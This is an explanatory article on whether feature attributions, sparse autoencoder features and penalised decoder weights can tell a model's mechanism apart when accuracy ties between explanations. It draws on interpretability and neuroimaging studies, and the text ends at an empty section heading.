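# Do feature attributions and sparse autoencoder features reveal a model's mechanism when accuracy cannot decide between explanations?

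## What it means for two explanations to fit equally well

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, which are set by training rather than written by its designers. Interpretability research tries to work out afterwards what those steps are. One common tool, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Another, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the network's internal state into a few pieces that a person may be able to recognise. Researchers check the results against measurable quantities such as predictive accuracy or reconstruction error.

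Several explanations can pass the same check with the same score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field shifting its attention from what researchers can observe inside a model to the problem of how those observations support an explanation of its mechanism. Ties between explanations are a large part of that problem.

### What the two methods produce

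As a working definition, a model's mechanism is the set of internal variables, and the dependencies between them, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that reverse-engineers trained networks, has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". In its example of a network that recognises rectangles, the "what" is an algorithm (find edges, find right angles, confirm that there are four) and the "where" is the set of units that carry out each step.

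An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or part of a word). A "feature" can be either an input quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, or a learned direction in the space of activations. A feature map is any assignment of weights or scores to features of either kind. It is sparse if most of the scores are zero, and smooth if related features have the same score.

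Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector with one number per feature that divides up the credit for a single prediction. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight βᵢ and adds up the results. If μᵢ is the feature's average value, its score is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature's score can be its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with weight 2, value 5 and average 3 scores 4. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for an average input. For nonlinear models, many researchers use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Both methods score features relative to a reference,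 here the average, and the scores depend on which reference is used.

An SAE works on activations instead of predictions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a code z, a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Dz

where the columns of D are the directions in the dictionary and b is a constant offset. The reconstruction error is h − ĥ. Training makes the squared error small while a penalty keeps the code sparse. Nothing in this standard objective refers to what the network's later layers do with the activation. For that reason Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, keep a feature's usefulness apart from its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what the model computes. A feature can be a good handle for steering a model, they point out, even when the mechanistic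 story about it is wrong.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two recipes for it:

- Recipe 1: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- Recipe 2: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Each recipe computes two intermediate values and then combines them.

| a | b | Recipe 1: a or b | Recipe 1: a and b | Recipe 2: a and not b | Recipe 2: b and not a | Output of both |
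|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two recipes give the same output on all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. But a system that follows Recipe 1 has the same intermediate values on (0,1) and (1,0), while a system that follows Recipe 2 has different ones. An observer who knows where the system keeps its intermediate values can therefore tell which recipe it follows by recording them once on each of these two inputs.

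An intervention, which changes an internal value and measures the effect on the output, also distinguishes the two recipes. Setting either intermediate value in Recipe 2 to 1 makes the output 1 on every input, because the last step is an "or", while setting "a and b" to 1 in Recipe 1 makes the output 0 on every input.

The proviso about location matters a lot because the parts of a trained network are not labelled. A researcher has to decide which neurons hold the intermediate values and which activations count as a 1, and Méloux and colleagues found that this freedom lets many incompatible explanations of one small XOR network pass. They call two explanations incompatible only if the two share a goal and a way of simplifying but differ in the algorithm or in its location. A description in logic gates and a description of the same network in matrix products are therefore not incompatible.

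Attribution scores don't distinguish the two recipes for XOR. For the input (1,1) with (0,0) as the reference, adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding b then returns it to 0, so a gets +1 and b gets −1. Adding b first reverses these contributions. Shapley values average over the two orders, so both inputs score zero under both recipes, even though each recipe reads both inputs. The recipes also receive matching scores on other inputs under many attribution methods, because these methods satisfy a condition that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance, which requires models that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. This requirement is sensible if the aim is to describe the function, but it prevents the scores from distinguishing between two mechanisms that compute it.

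### Ties between models, explanations and dictionaries

People say "equally good" about three different situations, and evidence about one of them often settles nothing about the others.

Two models can predict the same data equally well. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which two networks learned the same elliptical target boundary, both with an accuracy of about 0.99. The lines at which their hidden neurons switch on lay at different positions and angles. Part of such a mismatch comes from how the neurons are numbered, since the comparison matches them by number and renumbering them doesn't change what a network computes. If the networks still differ apart from the numbering, they have two different mechanisms, and neither mechanism is a mistaken account of the other.

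Two explanations can also fit one fixed model equally well, as the XOR recipes do when we have seen only a device's outputs. In this case there is only one model, and a researcher can inspect its internals. If ten retrained copies of a model yield ten different attributions, the variation is a finding about the training procedure, but it does not show that any attribution is wrong about the model it was computed from.

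Finally, two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values are equal on every input, such as (3,3). A dictionary that contains the directions (1,0) and (0,1) rebuilds this activation with the coefficients 3 and 3. A dictionary that contains (1,1) rebuilds it with the single coefficient 3. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the error cannot show which is closer to the mechanism. Sparsity favours the one-feature dictionary, but if the next layer uses only the first neuron, the two-feature dictionary is closer.

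*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a related distinction for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. It distinguishes the existence of several valid circuits in one network from loss-landscape degeneracy, in which many parameter settings do equally well, and from the "Hydra effect", in which other components compensate after an intervention.

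### How strong a tie between models can be

Equal accuracy is the weakest sense in which two explanations can fit equally well. Two classifiers that each get 90 cases out of 100 right may fail on entirely different cases, and so disagree on 20 of the 100. They may also differ on new kinds of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their performance varied on purpose-built stress tests. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

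Equal outputs on a whole dataset are a stronger form of agreement than equal accuracy, but the models can still differ on other inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded case, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give identical outputs on the data. On the unrecorded input (1,0), the first gives 2 and the second gives 1.

Even when two networks give equal outputs on every possible input, which is the strongest kind of tie, their internals can differ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for a network with two linear layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden activation W₁x, and the second multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, but the hidden activation becomes QW₁x. This freedom is so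 large that Braun and colleagues found weights that solve a classification task at minimum error while the hidden activations of its items form the shape of an elephant.

Considering only the weights that solve the task with the smallest total size removes most of the freedom in the hidden activations. Braun and colleagues prove that these activations are then unique up to rotation and reflection, so the training data alone determine how similar any two items' activations are. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also pushes it towards task-specific activations of this kind, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or to have low error on new data does not. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks with a wide enough hidden layer, while the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations.

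### Identifiability, and two ways to lose it

The smallest-weights assumption provides what statisticians call identifiability. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data, and call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. One quantity in a model can be identifiable even when another is not. For example, if y = (α + β)x plus noise, the values α = 1, β = 2 and α = 2, β = 1 imply the same distribution of the data, so no sample, however large, can reveal α. The sum α + β is identifiable because it has the same value in every equivalent structure.

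Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets fixed standards of validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states the condition more formally, as part of a proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Given the questions an explanation must answer, the set of admissible explanations and a measure of error, the task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from symmetries that everyone has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions asked and the answers allowed, not only on the network.

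Uniqueness can fail through underspecification, when the observations are too few or too weak to separate the candidates. Examples are the dataset in which x₁ always equals x₂ and a single equation in two unknowns, such as u + v = 10. A case where x₁ differs from x₂ would separate the candidates in the first example, and a second equation would do so in the second. Restricting the allowed answers, for instance to those with v = 0, would also leave a unique answer, but the uniqueness would come from the restriction and not from the evidence.

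It can also fail through overdetermination, when several routes inside the model are each sufficient for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is Y = A or B. Ablating either node alone, meaning fixing it at 0, leaves the output equal to X, so someone who removes one node at a time could conclude that neither matters. Someone who looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour finds three, namely A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are interchangeable.

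Setting A to 1 while X is 0 helps distinguish the circuits. The model outputs 1, but a circuit made of B alone predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit made of A alone, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. This case differs from underspecification, even though more tests can resolve both. Further evidence about the equation u + v = 10 would pick one solution and rule out the rest, whereas these tests show that the model had both routes all along, so it was a mistake to ask which one it used. The investigator in this example also knows in advance which nodes to set. In a large network, the redundant routes may depend on context, and finding the intervention that exposes them is an open problem.

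### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Two attributions can also look like competing explanations when one describes what in the world predicts the outcome and the other describes what the model computes.

The Shapley formula can give different scores for the same model and input, depending on the rule for filling in features that have not yet been revealed. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal and average zero in the data. The "interventional" rule draws unrevealed features from a reference distribution, regardless of the known features. Revealing x₂ then does not change the expected output, so for the input (1,1), x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The "observational" rule draws unrevealed features from their distribution given the known features. Revealing x₂ then also determines x₁, so each feature scores one half.

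In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional score was zero, but its observational score was not, because BMI correlates with features the model uses.

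Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In their test on loan data, resetting the features ranked highest by the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those ranked highest by the observational scores. For a linear model this is close to true by construction, since the interventional score is exactly the change caused by the reset. A biologist looking for genes cares little about any one model. In a simulated drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

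*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes these labels, arguing that observational scores are true to both the data and the model because they describe how inputs relate to the fitted model's outputs. That is fair if "the model" means its input-output statistics. But it does not make the scores evidence about mechanism, because they can give credit to a variable that the model never receives and so cannot use.

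Interventional scores fill in features without regard to one another, which can produce impossible inputs, such as a very heavy person with a tiny waist. The scores then depend partly on how the model behaves where it has no data. "Interventional" also refers only to changing the numbers fed to the model, so a score for waist circumference does not predict what would happen to a patient who lost weight. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions support such causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

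## Sparse and smooth weight maps with the same accuracy

The models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give the same outputs whenever x₁ equals x₂, but a training procedure has to return one of them. The choice usually depends on the penalty, a term that the procedure adds to the error to keep the weights small. One common penalty produces sparse weight maps and another produces smooth ones, and both kinds can predict equally well.

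A linear model's weights are its whole mechanism, so each map correctly describes its model. Using a map to learn about the process that produced the data is harder. Much of the work on this comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear models on brain scans and examine the weights to find out where in the brain the information is.

### How the penalty picks the map

Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

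(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

and the lasso picks the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term in each is the mean squared error over n cases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared penalty is also called L2, and the absolute penalty is called L1.

Suppose two predictors are near copies of each other and fitting the data requires a total weight of 1. The ridge penalty is 1² = 1 if one predictor gets all the weight and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the two split it evenly, so ridge spreads the weight across both. The lasso penalty is 1 either way, so a slight difference in how well the two predictors fit the sample is enough to put all the weight on one of them.

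To put numbers on this, let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, let their correlation be 0.99, and let y equal x₁. With λ = 0.1 the two methods give:

| | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (0.95, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ridge | (0.52, 0.43) | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The ridge and lasso predictions correlate at 0.998 across the data. They differ clearly at the input (1, 0), but such an input almost never occurs when the predictors correlate at 0.99. The lasso is closer to the truth here because the example sets y equal to x₁. If y depended equally on both predictors, ridge would be closer, and the lasso might select either one, depending on the sample.

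Functional MRI records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and neighbouring voxels have similar signals. A decoder is a model that predicts what a person was seeing or doing from the voxel values. In *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) point out that many different weight maps give the same error on the data, because a decoder usually has many more voxels than scans to learn from. They add that an L1 penalty picks a few voxels "somewhat randomly" from each group of similar ones.

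### Accuracy against stability

Varoquaux and colleagues measured how much the penalty matters in practice on 31 two-class problems from eight datasets, seven of functional MRI and one of anatomical scans. The problems included telling whether a person was looking at a face or a house and predicting gender from brain anatomy. Each had between 80 and 400 observations. The researchers kept the 20% of voxels that were individually most related to the target and trained two standard linear classifiers on them, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, each with an L1 and with an L2 penalty. For each problem, they held out half of the data in ten different ways, measured accuracy on the held-out half, and measured the stability of the map as the correlation between the weights from different splits.

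The choice of classifier made little difference, but the penalty made a large one. L2 maps were much more stable than L1 maps, but the sparse decoders predicted better overall, especially an L1 SVM whose weights the researchers averaged over several rounds of training. When the map matters, Varoquaux and colleagues suggest an L2 SVM at its default setting.

They also compared the accuracy that a researcher would estimate from the available data with the accuracy on the large held-out set. The typical error bars extended more than ten percentage points in each direction, so a single study with a hundred or so scans could rarely tell a sparse decoder from a smooth one by accuracy.

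Stability can't break the tie, because the more stable map may not be the true one. Varoquaux and colleagues note that a decoder that chose its map without looking at the data would be perfectly stable. Some of ridge's stability also comes from its penalty, which spreads the weight over correlated voxels in every sample, whether or not all of them matter. In the example above, ridge gave x₂ a weight of 0.43 when y depended only on x₁. We have good reason to doubt a map that changes from one half of the data to the other, but agreement between the halves may only reflect the penalty.

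### A large weight on a feature with no signal

A decoder can also give a large weight to a feature that carries no signal. This is a different problem from the one discussed so far, how to divide credit between features that both carry the signal.

Let s be the signal we want to decode and n be noise independent of it, each with variance 1. One voxel records x₁ = s + n and another records x₂ = n. The best linear decoder has the weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. The second voxel has zero correlation with the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first voxel's because it cancels the noise. Since (1, −1) is the correct solution to the prediction problem, this weight does not come from a penalty and would not disappear with a larger sample.

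The best-known remedy comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Instead of asking how the decoder combines the features, they ask how each feature varies with the decoder's output. Write the output as ŝ = w·x, and split the features into a part that follows the output and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

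x = aŝ + e

The vector a is the "activation pattern", and it is what we want. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes e and leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ = w·x, the left side is also equal to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Therefore

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying out gives

Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

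and Var(ŝ) is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The voxel without signal drops to zero.

The derivation assumes that the features have mean zero, which we can ensure by subtracting their averages, and that they are linearly related to the output. If there are several outputs, they must also be linearly independent, and we then divide by their covariance matrix. For a single output, we can always define the remainder e so that it is uncorrelated with ŝ, so the formula returns a pattern for any decoder. To interpret that pattern as a map of the signal, we have to assume that the decoder's output is a good estimate of the signal.

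The correction can mislead when the decoder is bad. Suppose the decoder uses only the first voxel, with weights (1, 0). Its output is then s + n, and the corrected pattern is (1, 0.5). The correction assigns 0.5 to the voxel without signal because that voxel varies with the noise the decoder failed to remove. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which applies the correction to predictions of age from brain connectivity, stresses that the covariance is with predicted age, not actual age. Penalties also affect the corrected pattern, since they change the decoder's output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* keeps only the size of each corrected value, on the grounds that its sign can still depend on the penalty and on correlations between sources.

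The correction turns the lasso and ridge maps from the earlier example into patterns Σw of (0.95, 0.94) and (0.95, 0.95), which leaves almost no disagreement between them. The pattern depends only on the features and the decoder's output, so any two linear decoders with the same outputs on the data have the same pattern, however different their weights.

The corrected map is therefore useful for locating a signal but not for telling two decoders apart. It can also misrepresent the decoder it came from. In this example, the pattern (1, 0) correctly describes the brain, but it assigns zero to the second voxel, which the decoder with weights (1, −1) reads. Fixing that voxel at zero would change the decoder's output from s to s + n. Chen and colleagues made a similar distinction for Shapley values, between scores that follow the data and scores that follow the model.

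### Can a better penalty make the weights readable?

Researchers might hope to avoid the correction by choosing a penalty that suits the brain, such as one that favours smooth patches by penalising differences between neighbouring voxels. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (Kia, 2016) reports that Haufe and colleagues concluded that adding such penalties, known as regularisation, cannot make the weights interpretable. Kia argues that this conclusion is too strong.

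Kia measures a decoder's interpretability by retraining it on many resampled versions of the data and averaging the cosine of the angle between each resulting map and the true map, the one the decoder should have found. A score of 1 means that the maps always point in the right direction. The score is the product of two others: reproducibility, which measures how closely the retrained maps agree with their own average, and representativeness, which measures how closely that average agrees with the true map. A decoder can therefore score low because its maps vary between resamples or because they are consistently wrong.

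He then takes a toy problem from Haufe and colleagues. The first feature is 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, the second is always 0, and correlated noise is added to both. The most accurate linear decoder gives the second feature twice the weight of the first because this cancels noise, as described above. Kia ran the lasso on samples with increasing λ. The best performance, 0.988 on a scale where 1 means no errors, came with an interpretability of only 0.45. A much stronger penalty removed the second feature, which raised interpretability to 1 and lowered performance to 0.929. Kia's amended conclusion is that regularisation does not reliably improve interpretability *if accuracy is the only criterion* for choosing the penalty.

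Both positions imply that tuning a decoder for accuracy may produce a misleading map. Kia's solution requires a second criterion, which in the toy problem is similarity to the true map, but a researcher with real data doesn't have the true map. The lasso could reach the true map only because that map was sparse. If both features had been near copies carrying the same signal, a strong L1 penalty could just as easily have removed one of them, and the map would have been wrong. The penalty can therefore help when its assumption of sparsity holds, but researchers need separate evidence that it does.

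Kia's experiment on real data used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from sensors around the head. The 16 participants looked at faces and scrambled faces. Each trial had 76,500 features, from 306 sensors at 250 time points. For each person, Kia trained lasso decoders with 15 values of λ, on 50 resampled training sets each. The true map was unknown, so he used the average response to faces minus the average response to scrambled faces in its place.

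| Average over 16 people | λ chosen for performance alone | λ chosen for performance and interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Reproducibility | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Representativeness | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Interpretability doubled, but some rise was inevitable because the second column comes from a rule that rewarded interpretability. The drop in performance, which averaged four points, is more informative. Choosing a decoder purely by its score gives slightly higher accuracy but a map that changes much more between samples.

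Kia acknowledges that how much the representativeness score means depends on the reference map. He also shows that, for a two-class decoder fitted by least squares without a penalty, Haufe's correction gives exactly this difference between the two averages, so he scored the lasso by how closely its raw weights resembled a corrected map. Kia argues for using a decoder rather than just plotting the averages because a decoder is more sensitive. A standard test that looks for clusters of sensors and time points with different averages found no significant effect in any of the 16 people, while the decoders could tell the two kinds of picture apart. That is a good argument for using a decoder to show that information is present, but it doesn't make the decoder's weights a better guide to where the information is.

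*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) offers a simple remedy for the trouble with weights, which is to interpret only a model's accuracy. To find where information is, researchers train a separate decoder on each region, or on a small window that moves across the brain, and map how well each one predicts. A voxel that only cancels noise in a distant voxel then doesn't improve the prediction, because the distant voxel isn't in its window. This lowers the resolution, since the results describe whole regions, and the map doesn't describe a mechanism. A region that contains information about faces might not pass that information on to anything else.

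### Predicting the brain from sparse autoencoder features

Kriegeskorte and Douglas extend the warning to encoding models, which predict each voxel's response from features of the stimulus. Even if such a model predicts well, the brain may not represent those features, because many other sets of features would have predicted equally well. They call the mistake of inferring representation from good prediction the "feature fallacy", a term they take from the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen.

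For example, suppose a voxel's response equals the feature f₁ and does not depend on f₂. We can also describe the stimuli with g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The response is then (g₁ + g₂)/√2, so both new features seem to matter. The sum of squared weights is 1 in either description, so ridge makes the same predictions from both. The lasso penalty is 1 for the first description and about 1.41 for the second. The lasso therefore favours the first description, which uses fewer features, but this preference comes from the penalty rather than the data.

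SAE features are an obvious thing to try in such a model, since people can often put a name to them. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, did so with high-resolution functional MRI of eight people, who each heard 200 sentences three times. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, and took the activations at layer 12, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. They compared three descriptions of a sentence:

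- the dense activation itself, with 2,304 values;
- the code from a standard SAE of a type called JumpReLU, with about 16,400 features;
- the code from a "Matryoshka" SAE, with about 32,000 features in five nested groups, trained so that the first group alone gives a rough reconstruction and each later group adds detail.

Every model also included surprisal, a proxy for how hard a sentence is to process, which is higher when the language model assigns the words a lower probability. For each voxel, the lasso selected features and ridge regression then refitted their weights. The researchers tested predictions on sentences not used for fitting.

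The Matryoshka features predicted about as well as the dense activations in all four voxel groups the study used for validation, and the JumpReLU features did somewhat worse. All three descriptions improved significantly on surprisal alone in voxels that respond more strongly to abstract or to concrete sentences, but none did in voxels that respond most to hard sentences.

The dense activations went through the same lasso step, and the models built on them kept about as many features as those built on the Matryoshka SAE, which kept 18 per voxel on average. Both maps therefore use few features, whereas the earlier examples compared a sparse map with a smooth one. These two maps differ in whether anyone can say what the features are, and their equal accuracy gives no reason to think that the brain uses one set rather than the other.

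The reader gains a list of hypotheses in words. Of 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences, 20 from each person, 156 had models with a negative weight on a feature for descriptions of places and scenes, and 144 had models with a positive weight on a feature for informal talk about emotions. These weights agree with earlier findings about the same voxels, which used human ratings of the sentences.

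Feature names can be misleading, though. Two of the features that the regressions selected most often were active on the first token of every sentence, so their averages over a sentence measured its number of tokens. Because all the sentences had the same number of words and rare words split into more tokens, these features measured rare vocabulary despite having no meaning of their own.

Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the lists repeat by dividing the sentences into two halves and running the selection on each. Of the 15 features chosen most often in each half, 11 were the same. Agreement was much lower for single voxels. Of all the features selected for a voxel in either half, on average 24% appeared in both for the abstract voxels and 19% for the concrete ones. That is far above chance with 32,000 features to choose from, and half the sentences is not much data. Still, the disagreement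 reflects the lasso's known tendency to pick arbitrarily among similar predictors. The list for a whole group of voxels is therefore much more reliable than the list for any single voxel.

The best evidence that the lists carry real information is anatomical. The researchers found a cluster of 32 voxels that neither processing difficulty nor abstractness explained, and whose models shared ten features, mostly to do with people, relationships and pronouns. They then searched for other voxels with the same profile, without using location. Five of the eight participants had more than three such voxels. Of the 178 voxels in those five participants, 143 (80%) lay in a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Among voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, 23% lay in that region.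 The regression had no access to location, so there is no reason to expect this result if the weights were merely convenient. The other three participants did not clearly show the profile, and the study did not test whether the voxels respond to reasoning about minds.

The sparse map therefore supports a statement about the brain such as "this voxel responds less to sentences that describe scenes". It doesn't show that the voxel encodes scenery, because anything correlated with scenery in these 200 sentences could explain the response equally well. New sentences that vary the scenery and hold everything else fixed would be the counterpart of the input (1, 0). The researchers list designing sentences to drive chosen voxels as a next step.

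The map is weaker evidence about the language model. Lepori and colleagues found that the 128 most general Matryoshka features, 0.4% of the total, predicted the brain's language regions better than all the remaining features together, and they take this as a sign of a deeper correspondence between brain and model. They rule out the explanation that the finer features were inactive on these sentences, but concede that a voxel, which pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, may be too coarse to show fine distinctions. However, the SAE's training ranks features as more general according to how much of the activations they help to rebuild, and this ranking doesn't show whether Gemma's later layers use them. Critics have questioned whether SAE features have any causal role in the models they come from. The researchers reply that this doesn't affect their method, which needs only a readable set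 of features that predicts the brain. The reply is sound, but it also means that good brain predictions are not evidence of how the language model computes.

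## Feature attributions across equally accurate models

The lasso and ridge models belong to the set of all models that predict an outcome about equally well. Few of these models are simple enough to understand from their weights, so researchers compare feature attributions instead. If they apply the same attribution method to every model, any differences in the scores come from the models or from estimation error.

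### The range of importance over all good models

Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

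Here E[L(f)] is the model's expected loss, or average error, over the whole population. The reference is often the best model in the class. Since nobody knows the true expected loss, researchers estimate it from a sample.

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues scramble the feature, giving each case a value from some other case. This keeps the feature's distribution but removes its connection with the outcome. They then define model reliance as a ratio:

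MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss without scrambling)

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest MR in the Rashomon set.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with variance 1, and y is x₁ plus noise of variance 1. Every model of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ makes the same predictions on the data and has a loss of 1. Scrambling x₁ adds 2w² to the loss, because the difference between two independent draws of x₁ has variance 2. The reliance on x₁ is therefore 1 + 2w². If w can take any value from 0 to 1, the model class reliance is [1, 3] for x₁ and, by symmetry, for x₂. If w is unrestricted, there is no upper limit. The models' predictions differ only when x₁ and x₂ are unequal, which never happens in the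 data but does after scrambling.

A narrow range is more informative. If its lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature, and if its upper end is close to 1, none does. But separate ranges for each feature can miss a trade-off between them. In the example, both ranges include 1, although no good model ignores both features. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) captures the trade-off by giving each model a vector of its reliance on every feature. In the example, these vectors run from (1, 3) through (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 1).

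Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial model with secret workings that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They fitted a flexible class of models to predict the COMPAS score from public criminal records, then calculated how much the good models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS. That assumption is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but the models' accuracy can't confirm it.

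Fisher and colleagues describe the method's computation for linear and kernel models but leave it as an open problem for neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that importance measures computed over the Rashomon set are unstable when the data change slightly.

### Matching labels and different SHAP scores

Model class reliance describes a feature's importance over a whole dataset. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) instead looks at individual predictions using SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

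Thackshanaramana trained five classifiers on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. Four of them (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) combine many decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions about their features. The fifth, logistic regression, is linear. On average, all five gave the same yes/no label on 68.3% of the test cases. For these cases, Thackshanaramana computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of models' SHAP scores, which is 1 if two models rank the features identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. This gave 93,510 comparisons, from ten pairs of models on each of 9,351 cases.

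The correlation fell below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons, and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The top-ranked features also differed. On census data used to predict income, XGBoost's top three were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore flag one model and not the other, even on cases where both made the same prediction.

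A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class drives the disagreement. That fits the linear and tree-based models well, but two neural networks agree only slightly more than models from different classes do. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation.

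In the experiment that Thackshanaramana treats as central, two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had one of 0.369. The two XGBoost models were probably identical, because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, which the main study used. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's conclusion that randomness in training plays no part.

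The choice of software may also account for some of the gap between model classes. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP estimator for the trees and another for logistic regression, and the two can differ in how they fill in unrevealed features. The gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 in a check on five datasets using LIME, which treats every model alike by fitting a small linear model around each case. Thackshanaramana attributes the change to LIME's linear approximation. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them.

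### Equal labels do not mean equal functions

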